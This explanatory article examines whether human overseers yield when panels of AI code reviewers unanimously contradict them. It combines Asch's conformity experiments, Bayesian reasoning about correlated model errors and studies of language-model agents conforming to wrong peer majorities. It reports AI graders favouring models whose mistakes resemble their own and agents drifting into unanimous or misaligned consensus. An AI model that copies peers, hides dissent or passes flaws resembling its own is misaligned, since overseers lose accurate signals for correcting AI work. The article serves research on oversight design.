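# Whether human overseers give in when several AI systems confidently disagree with them

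## A human overseer contradicted by several AI systems

A human overseer is a person whose job is to check, approve or stop what AI systems do or conclude. Oversight only works if an overseer who spots a mistake sticks to the objection. That becomes harder when several AI systems review the same case and all confidently report, with reasons, that nothing is wrong.

Suppose an engineer reviewing changes to an online shop's software flags one as unsafe. The change removes a lock from the function that pays refunds, and she thinks two refund requests for the same order could arrive at the same instant and both go through. Three AI reviewers each conclude that the change is safe. The first points out that the function checks for an earlier refund before it pays. The second notes that requests wait in a queue, which handles them one at a time. The third has run the tests for duplicate refunds,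 and they pass. All three observations are true, but the engineer is still right. The shop runs on several servers, each with its own queue, so two servers can both check for an earlier refund, find none, and pay. The tests miss this because they send the duplicates one after the other. The engineer doesn't know about the separate queues, so she has only a suspicion based on experience to weigh against three articulate replies.

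The three AI reviewers form a panel, which is a group of AI systems, or instances of one system, that each give the overseer a verdict on the same case. A panel is unanimous when all its members give the same verdict. The engineer's objection is a correct dissent, meaning that an overseer disagrees with the AI systems and is right. Nobody can tell at the time that the dissent is correct, so any rule that protects her objection also protects objections from overseers who are mistaken.

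### Where people meet several AI reviewers

Software teams already work in a similar way. On GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, a team can require approvals before a proposed change, called a pull request, joins the main program. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that GitHub's assistant, Copilot, now gives the same pull request to several AI reviewers that work independently. The cheapest tier, Lite, uses four reviewers. Balanced, the default since October according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), uses three, plus another AI reviewer that checks their findings. Max uses eight reviewers across three models.

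The extra reviewers help. At a budget of $3 per review, two models from different companies together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in GitHub's benchmark, against 61.3% for the best setup with one model. But they still miss many issues. GitHub estimates that Balanced caught 61% of the issues in its tests and Max caught 67%. A person who sees a problem that no AI reviewer reported may well have found a real one.

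However, the approver rarely sees each reviewer's findings separately, because Copilot merges them into a single review. In Lite, it does this by a vote in which Copilot publishes a comment when enough reviewers flag the same issue, so a bug that only one of them spotted can be left out. Suppose one of the four had also flagged the risk of double refunds that worried the engineer. That reviewer would have been her ally, meaning another participant who sides with the person the majority contradicts, but the vote could have removed its comment before she saw it.

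Every GitHub Copilot code review states whether Copilot considers the change ready to approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that assessment alone does not count toward the approvals a change needs, but administrators can enable Copilot approvals that do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also moved toward letting AI approve changes. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described a team of AI agents that examines nearly every pull request inside the company, with approval "still a human call". *Introducing Claude Ship* (November 2026) announced that Claude can approve the pull requests that a team's policy allows. People still decide whether to approve the rest, which are presumably riskier.

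Many human overseers are poorly placed to disagree with AI systems. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, a reviewer who only half understands a change has little basis for disagreeing with several AI systems that explain it fluently.

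### Two reasons for giving in

Conformity here means changing an answer towards a group's, whatever the reason. It includes sensible changes of mind as well as weak ones, although the word implies criticism in everyday speech.

Psychologists have long distinguished two causes of yielding, following Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955). Under informational influence, people yield because they take the others' agreement as evidence that the others are right. The engineer might reason that three reviewers have looked at the code, that each gave a different reason for calling it safe, and that she has probably overlooked something. Whether this is good reasoning depends on how much the AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Under normative influence, people yield to avoid the discomfort or social consequences of disagreeing. An AI reviewer can't snub the engineer, but a colleague is waiting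 for the change, and her manager can see that she delayed it despite three favourable reviews.

Some people feel normative pressure from AI systems, meaning pressure to go along with a group whether or not they think it is right. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI models on prediction tasks and asked for written comments. One participant followed the AI systems because "the majority seemed more correct", which is informational influence. Another, faced with a majority of AI advisers, wrote "I felt I had to go along".

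Two more terms describe whether the person's belief changes. Compliance means giving a different answer without believing it. The engineer, for example, approves the change but still thinks it will pay some refunds twice. Conversion means that her belief changes too, and she approves it because she now thinks it is safe. Informational influence tends to lead to conversion and normative influence to compliance. But normative influence can also lead to conversion, since people can talk themselves into a view that is comfortable to share.

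Which remedy can work depends on why the engineer gave in. If the three replies persuaded her, she needs more evidence. A test that sends two refund requests to two servers at the same time could expose the fault, as could a note that none of the AI reviewers had checked how many servers the shop uses. A confidential channel for objections wouldn't help her, because she no longer has an objection.

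If she still believes the change has a fault and approved it to avoid a fuss, more proof would help her little, except perhaps in arguing her case. She needs a safer way to object, such as a button that holds the change for a second look without requiring her to win the argument first. A company that sees only her approval can't tell whether she changed her mind, so it has to ask her privately what she thinks.

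### First answer, advice, final answer

Most of the experiments on AI advice use a simple procedure that researchers call the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who decides. It has three steps:

1. The person sees a case and gives a first answer alone.
2. The person sees the advice, from one AI system or from several.
3. The person gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first or different.

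In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, participants read a profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about the person it described, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI models' predictions one at a time, each with a short explanation, and made a second prediction and confidence rating. When the models disagreed, Tsuchiya and Baba counted following the majority as following the AI.

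The first answer lets researchers distinguish people who gave in from people who agreed with the AI all along. It also makes the experiment unlike much real oversight. A developer who opens a pull request, for example, may find Copilot's assessment already there and so never form a separate opinion to compare with the final one. Writing down a first answer may also make people more likely to defend it. A participant who answers alone at a screen has no manager or waiting colleague, so the procedure probably measures informational influence better than normative influence.

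### The measures, worked through on ten cases

Three numbers come out of the procedure. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI answer. It counts good and bad switches alike, so researchers add two measures that take account of who was right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits both to Schemmer and colleagues (2023), and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets them out as fractions:

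- RSR, relative positive self-reliance, is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Divide the correct answers kept by the correct answers kept plus the correct answers given up.
- RAIR, relative positive AI reliance, is how often people who were wrong at first switch when the AI is right. Divide the wrong answers corrected by the wrong answers corrected plus the wrong answers kept.

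Here are ten invented code changes, each with a unanimous panel.

| Change | Truth | Overseer's first answer | Panel | Overseer's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | agreed, both right |
| 2 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | agreed, both wrong |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | kept a correct objection |
| 4 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | gave up a correct objection |
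| 5 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | gave up a correct objection |
| 6 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | dropped a wrong objection |
| 7 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | dropped a wrong objection |
| 8 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | dropped a wrong objection |
| 9 | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | clung to a wrong objection |
| 10 | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | accepted a correct warning |

Changes 1 and 2 are excluded because the overseer and the panel agreed from the start. The overseer switched in six of the eight remaining changes (4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10), so the switch rate is 6/8, or 75%. She was right at first in changes 3, 4 and 5 but kept her answer only in change 3, so her RSR is 1/3, or 33%. The panel was right in changes 6 to 10, and she switched to its answer in four of those five, so her RAIR is 4/5, or 80%.

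She ends with six correct answers out of ten. Her own first answers would have scored four, so the advice helped her. But the panel alone would also have scored six, so she added nothing to its accuracy. Some researchers would not call this appropriate reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a framework in which reliance counts as appropriate only when the person and AI together do better than either alone.

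Change 2, an unsafe change that everyone passed, doesn't affect any of the three measures. RSR also depends on cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, which are rare with good AI systems. If this overseer had held to one more objection in the table, their score would have doubled. A lucky guess also counts as a correct first answer. Because all three measures use only the answers people give, they can't distinguish compliance from conversion, though confidence ratings give some indication.

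### The two errors

People who design oversight have to weigh two errors, an overseer giving up a correct objection and an overseer clinging to a wrong one. The first lowers RSR and the second lowers RAIR. Researchers often use the broader terms over-reliance, for accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, for neglecting correct advice. They have paid more attention to over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counted 13 studies that measured over-reliance and eight that measured under-reliance.

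Wrong objections are fairly common and can sound as sensible as right ones. Pogorelec describes a GitHub example in which one AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Code in another file already handled missing products, so Copilot had good reason to drop the warning. A human reviewer who raised the same objection and refused to withdraw it would have blocked a sound change.

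An overseer can easily avoid either error by accepting the other. One who never yields has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, and one who always yields has an RSR of 0% and a RAIR of 100%. A design that raises RSR therefore achieves little if RAIR falls by as much, and a study that reports only one of the two can make stubbornness look like good judgement.

Overall accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. On the ten changes, an overseer who always yields gets six right, the same as the overseer in the table. So does a stubborn one who keeps all three correct objections, accepts the warning about change 10 and drops only one of the four wrong objections. Their errors do different damage, though. The overseer who always yields lets four unsafe changes through. The one in the table lets three through and blocks one safe change, while the stubborn one lets one through and blocks three safe changes.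 If an unsafe change takes ten hours to repair and blocking a safe one causes an hour of delay, the totals are 40, 31 and 13 hours. If the two figures are swapped, as might be fair when the changes are urgent security fixes, the order reverses. How much protection a dissenting overseer should have therefore depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does in the work at hand.

The evidence on how overseers behave comes from theory, experiments with human majorities and minorities, studies of groups of robots and chatbots, studies of panels of AI advisers, and trials with experts. Few studies have directly tested working overseers against several AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba note that most studies of AI advice assume a single adviser, and they recruited their own participants on a crowdsourcing platform.

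## When agreement among AI systems is good evidence

An overseer is sometimes right to give in when several AI systems contradict her, because their shared answer is evidence about the case. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the systems are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### The odds calculation

Suppose experience makes the engineer 80% sure that the refund change is unsafe. Her odds are 4 to 1, because when she feels this sure, she is right four times for every time she is wrong. Suppose also that each AI reviewer judges 70% of such changes correctly.

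One reviewer concludes that the change is safe. If the engineer is right, the reviewer has made a mistake, which had a 30% chance of happening. If she is wrong, the reviewer got it right, which had a 70% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two chances:

4 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of 1.71 / 2.71, or 63%. She should be less sure than before but keep her answer.

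Now suppose three reviewers disagree with her and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. The ratio then applies three times:

4 × (0.3 / 0.7)³ = 0.31

That leaves her 24% sure the change is unsafe, so she should think it is probably safe. But if the three reviewers always make the same mistakes, the other two replies add no evidence, and she should remain 63% sure it is unsafe.

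Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to mix them is to say that with probability *c* the three reviewers share a single draw, so that all are right or all are wrong together, and that otherwise they are independent. Then:

- the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3*c* + 0.027(1 − *c*)
- the chance that all three are right is 0.7*c* + 0.343(1 − *c*)

The engineer should keep her answer as long as her odds stay above 1, which requires four times the first chance to exceed the second. That simplifies to 0.735*c* > 0.235, or *c* above about 0.32.

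| *c* | How sure the engineer should be after three disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 24% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.32 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 58% |
| 1 (always err together) | 63% |

These figures cover only what she should believe, not what she should do. Even at 24%, she might reasonably run another test, because a roughly one-in-four chance of paying refunds twice is a large risk.

### What the calculation assumes

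The most important assumption is that the engineer's errors are independent of the AI systems' errors. If she is wrong on 20 of 100 cases and a single reviewer is wrong on 30, independence means both are wrong on about 6. That leaves 24 cases where only the reviewer is wrong and 14 where only she is, so she is right in 63% of their disagreements. If they tend to get the same hard cases wrong, they might both be wrong on 12. She would then be right in 18 disagreements and wrong in 8, or right in 69%. If the reviewer is more accurate than she is, the same kind of overlap lowers her share. The assumption fails altogether if she read the AI replies before deciding, because her 80% accuracy then already reflects them.

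The calculation also assumes that her 80% is well calibrated, that the 70% holds for this kind of change, and that the reviewers are equally good at recognising safe and unsafe changes. It counts each reply only as a vote, but a reviewer that points to a line of code she had overlooked gives her a reason to switch that accuracy figures don't capture.

A more basic limit is that shared errors justify the engineer in keeping her answer only because she is more reliable here than any single reviewer. If each reviewer were right 92% of the time, one disagreement would lower the probability that she is right from 80% to 26%, and she should switch whatever the value of *c*. An overseer who wants to hold out against very accurate systems needs a better reason than their tendency to err together.

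In this model, the threshold for *c* falls from 0.32 to about 0.07 when the panel grows to nine unanimous reviewers. Nine independent reviewers with 70% accuracy would all be right only 4% of the time, so when all nine agree, a shared draw becomes the more likely explanation. This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that reviewers are either fully independent or all share one draw, but it is still reasonable to be a little suspicious of complete agreement among many mediocre judges.

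### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers call the mistakes that AI systems share correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher overlap, with the models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

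Those figures can't stand in for *c*, because two wrong systems always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. For these questions, it matters whether the systems are wrong on the same cases, which is usually measured by the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are always wrong on the same cases. In the model above, it equals *c*.

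*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among three recent models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, when they choose the better of two responses to a prompt. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the models were right 71% of the time and their errors correlated at 0.60. These figures are very close to those in the worked example, and the models' unanimous disagreement would leave the engineer 56% sure of her answer. She should keep it, though with far less confidence than before. On 400 pairs from a different benchmark, the same models were right 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56. She should give in there, because their unanimous disagreement would leave her only 17% sure. If their errors had been independent, she would have been less than 1% sure.

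People share errors too, but apparently less than AI systems do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier work puts the correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted error correlation into a number of independent votes. For *n* systems whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Nine models from seven families, judging how one sentence relates to another, had a correlation of 0.39, equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The figure for human annotators was 5.8. However, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be minority readings of ambiguous sentences.

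### More capable models, and more varied ones

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared competence. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) did this with a measure that takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their datasets. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of it, since Goel and colleagues saw only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

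As models improve, an overseer has less reason to trust her own judgment over any one model's, but she also has less reason to count agreement from a second or third model as further evidence.

Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. If the same happens with code, an AI reviewer will be more likely to pass the kinds of bugs it would write. This is a concern for organisations that let AI agents review their own work.

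The obvious way to reduce shared error is to use different models, because running several copies of one model adds little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, when small models made rough numerical estimates, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. A model's repeated answers to a question varied randomly around a typical answer that was itself inaccurate. Averaging answers from more copies reduces the random variation but not the shared error.

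Using different models helps more, but choosing them from different companies guarantees little. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers 17 models that answer questions about images, the correlation was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. Hossain and colleagues found no such gap on their main benchmark, where the correlation was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Some likely reasons, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), are that companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. The paper also describes research on software in which combining models made failures less correlated but improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict. Hossain and colleagues found the most independence between a leading model and a small open-weight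 one, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so each of their votes was worth less.

Using different models also doesn't help when they all lack the same information. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that a panel of any size checks the work against a specification it didn't write and can't question. The three AI reviewers of the refund change could come from three companies and still all miss the fault if each of them read the code but none had the list of servers.

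### Why a panel's own record is better than a correlation

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that panels of AI systems with identical accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member is wrong. In the worked example, three reviewers are each 70% accurate, with a correlation of 0.32 between each pair. If the simple mixture describes their errors, the engineer should be 50% sure she is right. With the same accuracy and correlation, she should be only 9% sure if the reviewers mostly fail in pairs and hardly ever all at once, and 60% sure if no two ever fail together without the third.

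Chen's measurements suggest that real models all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. On 330 maths problems, 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 (5.2%), while the correlations predicted 2.3%. However, 17 is a small number of problems, and the models didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer.

An overseer therefore needs to know how often this particular panel has been unanimous and wrong on similar cases. Kohli's nine models gave a unanimous verdict on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them, or 91%. If their errors were independent, the expected figure would be 99.99%. The panel gave ten right unanimous verdicts for every wrong one, so an overseer who was 80% sure of her answer before the panel unanimously disagreed should divide her odds of 4 to 1 by 10, which leaves her 29% sure. She should usually give in, then, even to a panel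 with heavily correlated errors. But she would be right to keep considerable doubt, whereas nine independent models would have left her almost none.

### When AI systems follow one another

The systems discussed so far answered separately. In many products and experiments, AI agents can read one another's answers before giving their own, which is another way they can come to agree.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments from the 1950s for 12 open-weight models that can read images. The models compared line lengths, matched colours or matched numbers of dots. The researchers kept only images that a model got right with certainty when it answered alone, then added wrong answers to the prompt and attributed them to other participants. Errors rose with the number of wrong answers, and some models eventually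 gave the group's answer almost every time. Conformity also increased when the images were harder and, for most models, when the prompt said that other participants would see the answer.

Conformity in those tests fell markedly when a fifth of the replies were correct, and almost vanished when half were. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with text questions. Twelve open-weight models were given the unanimous wrong answers of seven peers. They switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no label, and in 17.4% when the prompt described both the model and its peers as AI assistants. A correct ally from the same group as the majority made no real difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other, conformity rose to 21.4%.

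The two studies also differ on who has influence. Bellina and colleagues found that models conformed less to "chatbots" than to ordinary participants, while Soffer and colleagues found that they conformed more to fellow AIs. The prompts may explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues told the model that it was one of the AI assistants in the group, whereas in the other study "chatbots" was one of several labels for outsiders, along with "kids" and "judges".

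Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved conformity in the study by Soffer and colleagues, from 13.3% to 6.7%. But they cite work by Qu and colleagues in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct consensus. Human overseers face the same trade-off between resisting a wrong consensus and accepting a correct one. Both studies used open-weight models and invented peers, so their rates are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems do in a real panel.

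Agreement can even arise with no evidence behind it. In a *Science Advances* paper, *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale* (2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary options. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, explains that the options were random letters and that the agents took turns looking at everyone's current choice and choosing again. Nobody told them to agree. Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always became unanimous, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports that agents could agree in groups of up to about 30 with Llama 3 70B and about 80 with GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in a group of 1,000, the largest in the experiment.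 Neither option was correct, so even unanimous agreement among 1,000 agents was not evidence of anything except where the group had started.

The same group then looked at questions on which models do have a leaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. They found that one formula describes an agent's chance of choosing opinion A:

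P(A) = ½ [tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents that currently hold A minus the share that hold B, *h* is the model's own leaning and β is how strongly the majority pulls it. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. With invented values of β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, a mild leaning towards A, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time. If 90% of the others hold B, it chooses A only 8% of the time, so the group keeps its majority for B. With Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. On others, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, the model's leaning was strong enough that the group returned to it from any starting point. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, likewise found that interaction could magnify models' biases, create new ones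 or overturn their individual preferences, depending on group size.

### Independent and manufactured unanimity

An overseer who reads "three out of three reviewers consider this safe" can't tell whether three systems reached that verdict separately or two of them followed the third. In the earlier example, each reviewer was 70% accurate. If the first answers alone and each of the others copies it half the time and otherwise answers independently, all three are right in 0.7 × 0.85² = 51% of cases and all wrong in 0.3 × 0.65² = 13%. Copying therefore raises the share of unanimous verdicts from 37% to 63%, but lowers their accuracy from 93% to 80%. The engineer's confidence should now be about 50%, instead of the 24% justified when the reviewers were independent.

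AI reviewers should still be allowed to confer. If one of them finds the list of servers, the others should be able to read about it, and a panel that shares findings may well be more accurate than its members were alone. But the overseer should then count the panel's verdict once. Suppose discussion raised the panel's accuracy to 85%. One verdict at that accuracy would leave the engineer 41% sure, while three separate votes would leave her 2% sure, so she would be badly mistaken to count the panel's verdict as three votes.

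Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each system's answer before it sees the others. GitHub's Copilot reviewers already work independently, which prevents them from copying each other but not from missing the same problems. Keeping the first answers also preserves evidence that a final count leaves out. Suppose the log shows that two of the engineer's three reviewers first rated the change unsafe, then switched after reading the third reviewer's reply. If that reply contains no new fact about the code, she can ignore the switches and use the first answers. If the reviewers' errors are independent, having two agree with her and one disagree would make her 90% sure that the change is unsafe.

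## Conformity to human majorities, in person and online

How overseers will react to a unanimous panel is a different question from how much its verdict should count. Psychologists have studied people who face unanimous opposition since the 1950s, nearly always with human opponents. Their experiments can't settle how people treat AI systems, but they do isolate influences that the engineer feels all at once, such as the number of reviewers against her and the fact that colleagues can see her decision.

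### Asch's line-judging experiment

Solomon Asch, who taught at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, set up a disagreement in which one person was plainly right and everyone else was plainly wrong. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, describes the procedure in detail:

1. A student invites another student to join an experiment on vision, which supposedly needs one more person. The newcomer finds a group already waiting. They are all confederates, meaning people who secretly work with the experimenter, and they leave free the seat that comes next to last in the answering order.
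2. The experimenter puts up two cards. One shows a single line and the other shows three lines, numbered 1 to 3. One of the three is as long as the single line, and the others differ from it by at least three quarters of an inch.
3. Everyone calls out a number in turn.
4. The group does this 18 times. In six rounds, including the first two, the confederates answer correctly. In the other 12, called the critical trials, they all call out the same wrong number.
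5. The experimenter interviews the subject and explains what was really going on.

The confederates had instructions to speak firmly but not to argue, stare at the subject or look surprised. They gave no reasons for their answers, unlike the engineer's three AI reviewers.

The task was very easy. Of 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, 35 made no mistakes, and the group's error rate was 0.7%. The 123 subjects who faced a majority gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical trials. When the majority was right, they made three errors in 738 answers.

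The average conceals very large differences between people:

| Errors on 12 critical trials | Subjects | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 35 | 15% |
| 4 to 7 | 24 | 24% |
| 8 to 11 | 29 | 48% |
| 12 | 6 | 13% |

Thirty-five people, a little over a quarter of the subjects, made about three-fifths of the errors. People also tended to keep responding to the majority as they had at the start. In a longer version of the experiment with 36 critical trials, nobody who held out for the first eight gave in later, and the group's error rate hardly rose over the trials.

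These results translate roughly into RSR, the share of correct first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. Asch didn't record a first answer, but the students who judged alone were almost always right, so his subjects kept a correct answer about 63% of the time. RAIR can't be estimated because the majority never had the chance to correct a subject's mistake.

### Why the subjects yielded

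The interviews showed both kinds of influence. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes some subjects who quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right, and others who went along so as "not to spoil your results". Some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Among those who never yielded, a few came to believe that the majority was correct but felt obliged to report what they saw. This is the reverse of compliance, in which people change their answer but not their belief.

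In the interviews, many of the subjects who yielded said they had suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker. An overseer who knows that AI reviewers may copy one another could therefore still give in to them. All the subjects who yielded also underestimated how often they had conformed, so a company that asks its overseers how often they give in to AI systems will probably get a figure that is too low.

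Asch tried several changes to the task, mostly with groups of 11 to 19 subjects. Subjects made more errors when the differences between the lines were smaller. When 18 subjects compared one line with another, they erred on 57% of critical trials if the lines differed by a quarter of an inch, and on 26% if they differed by three quarters. Most software faults are harder to see than either of these differences. A few people still went along with the majority when the lines differed by seven inches.

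An overseer usually has two options, approve or object, while Asch's subjects chose among three lines. When Asch removed the third line, the overall error rate barely changed, at 40.8%, but subjects split more sharply between resisting and conforming. Of 17 subjects, ten made at most two errors and five went along with the majority every time.

Asch also told 11 subjects that he would measure the lines with a ruler at the end and show them which answers had been correct. They erred on 36.7% of critical trials, almost exactly the usual rate. Engineers similarly know that a fault they let through may come to light later. Asch's result is a reason to doubt that this knowledge makes them much less likely to conform, although 11 people are too few to show that it has no effect.

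Asch's confederates were wrong on two-thirds of the trials, whereas a panel of AI reviewers is right much more often. Asch found a hint that people defer less to a majority with a better record, contrary to what one might expect. Subjects erred on 53% of critical trials when the majority was wrong in 12 of 14 rounds, and on 26% when it was wrong in six of 32, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. His subjects could check each answer with their own eyes, so they had little need for the majority's record. The engineer can't see the shop's servers, so she may rely on the panel's record much more.

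### The size of the majority

Asch varied the number of opponents from one to 15:

| Opponents | Errors on critical trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 35.2% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 9 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Increasing the number of opponents from one to three made the error rate almost nine times as high, and adding 12 more made practically no difference. If people react to AI reviewers in the same way, a company that goes from one reviewer to three puts its overseers under much more pressure, while going from three to eight adds little.

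That pattern doesn't fit either simple case: each additional opponent should add weight if opponents judge independently, and their number shouldn't matter if they always err together. Asch's subjects couldn't know whether the others were judging independently. Those who suspected that everyone was following the first speaker had a good reason to ignore the later answers, but the jump in conformity from one opponent to three suggests that few subjects reasoned that way consistently.

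### An ally, or just another dissenter

Asch found that the majority lost most of its power when it was no longer unanimous. In one variation, the subject had an ally, either a second unsuspecting student or a confederate told to answer truthfully, who gave the correct answer every time. Subjects with an ally erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. They described warm feelings towards the ally and said he had given them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had stayed independent.

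The ally might have helped because he was right or simply because he disagreed with the rest. To find out, Asch brought in a confederate who contradicted both the majority and the subject. Each card had two wrong lines, one worse than the other, so he could arrange this in two ways:

- **The dissenter is less wrong than the majority.** The majority picks the worst line, and the dissenter picks the other wrong one. The majority's effect fell by about a third. Most of the remaining errors were moderate ones, so subjects who gave way tended to choose the dissenter's line.
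- **The dissenter is more wrong than the majority.** The majority picks the moderately wrong line, and the dissenter picks the worst. Errors fell to 9%, about as low as with an ally who was right.

A dissenter can help a person hold on to a correct answer even when the dissenter's own answer is wrong. This may be because visible disagreement shows that the question is open and that objecting is allowed. The less extreme dissenter may have helped less because he offered subjects a compromise between the majority's answer and the correct one, though Asch's figures don't show why the effects differed.

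Suppose one of the engineer's AI reviewers had objected to the refund change for a mistaken reason, such as a slow database query. That reviewer wouldn't share her objection, but its dissent might still make it easier for her to speak up. These experiments can't show whether AI dissent works like human dissent. If it does, a system that merges several reviews and drops minority comments removes this support, even if the dropped comments are wrong.

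A subject can also lose an ally partway through. In another variation, a confederate answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of the 27 subjects stayed completely independent during them. When he then joined the majority, the subjects' errors jumped to roughly the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. An AI reviewer that first raises the same concern as the engineer, then withdraws it after reading the other replies, is closer to the ally who changed sides. She may take the withdrawal as a considered judgment that she is wrong, even if the reviewer merely followed the others.

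These variations concern how an ally helps someone keep an opinion. A dissenting minority can also change the majority's minds, which is a separate effect.

### Replications since Asch

Later researchers have usually found less conformity than Asch did, though still a good deal. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used some version of the line task. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an average error rate of 25% across the 44 of those studies that strictly followed Asch's procedure. In the United States, conformity had declined since the 1950s.

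Bond and Smith also found that conformity tended to be higher in collectivist countries. It was related to all three of the surveys they used to rate countries as more individualist or more collectivist. Women conformed more than men on average. Who makes up the majority also seems to matter. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) describes a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which students yielded more to members of their own group than to outsiders. An overseer may well see AI systems as outsiders, which would weaken their influence, though experiments with robots and chatbots test this more directly.

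Franzen and Mader ran one of the largest replications. They recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus in spring 2021 and analysed the answers of 202. They excluded four who failed an attention check, three who saw through the experiment and one whose stated gender didn't fit their analysis. Each participant sat with five confederates and answered fifth out of six. The confederates answered six of the ten line tasks wrongly.

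Participants who received only a fixed fee of 20 Swiss francs erred on 33% of these six tasks, with rates ranging from 10% to 47% across tasks. Since nobody judged the lines alone, a few of the errors on closely matched lines may have been honest mistakes. But participants made almost no errors when the confederates were right, and the average error rate is close to what Asch found some 70 years earlier in another country.

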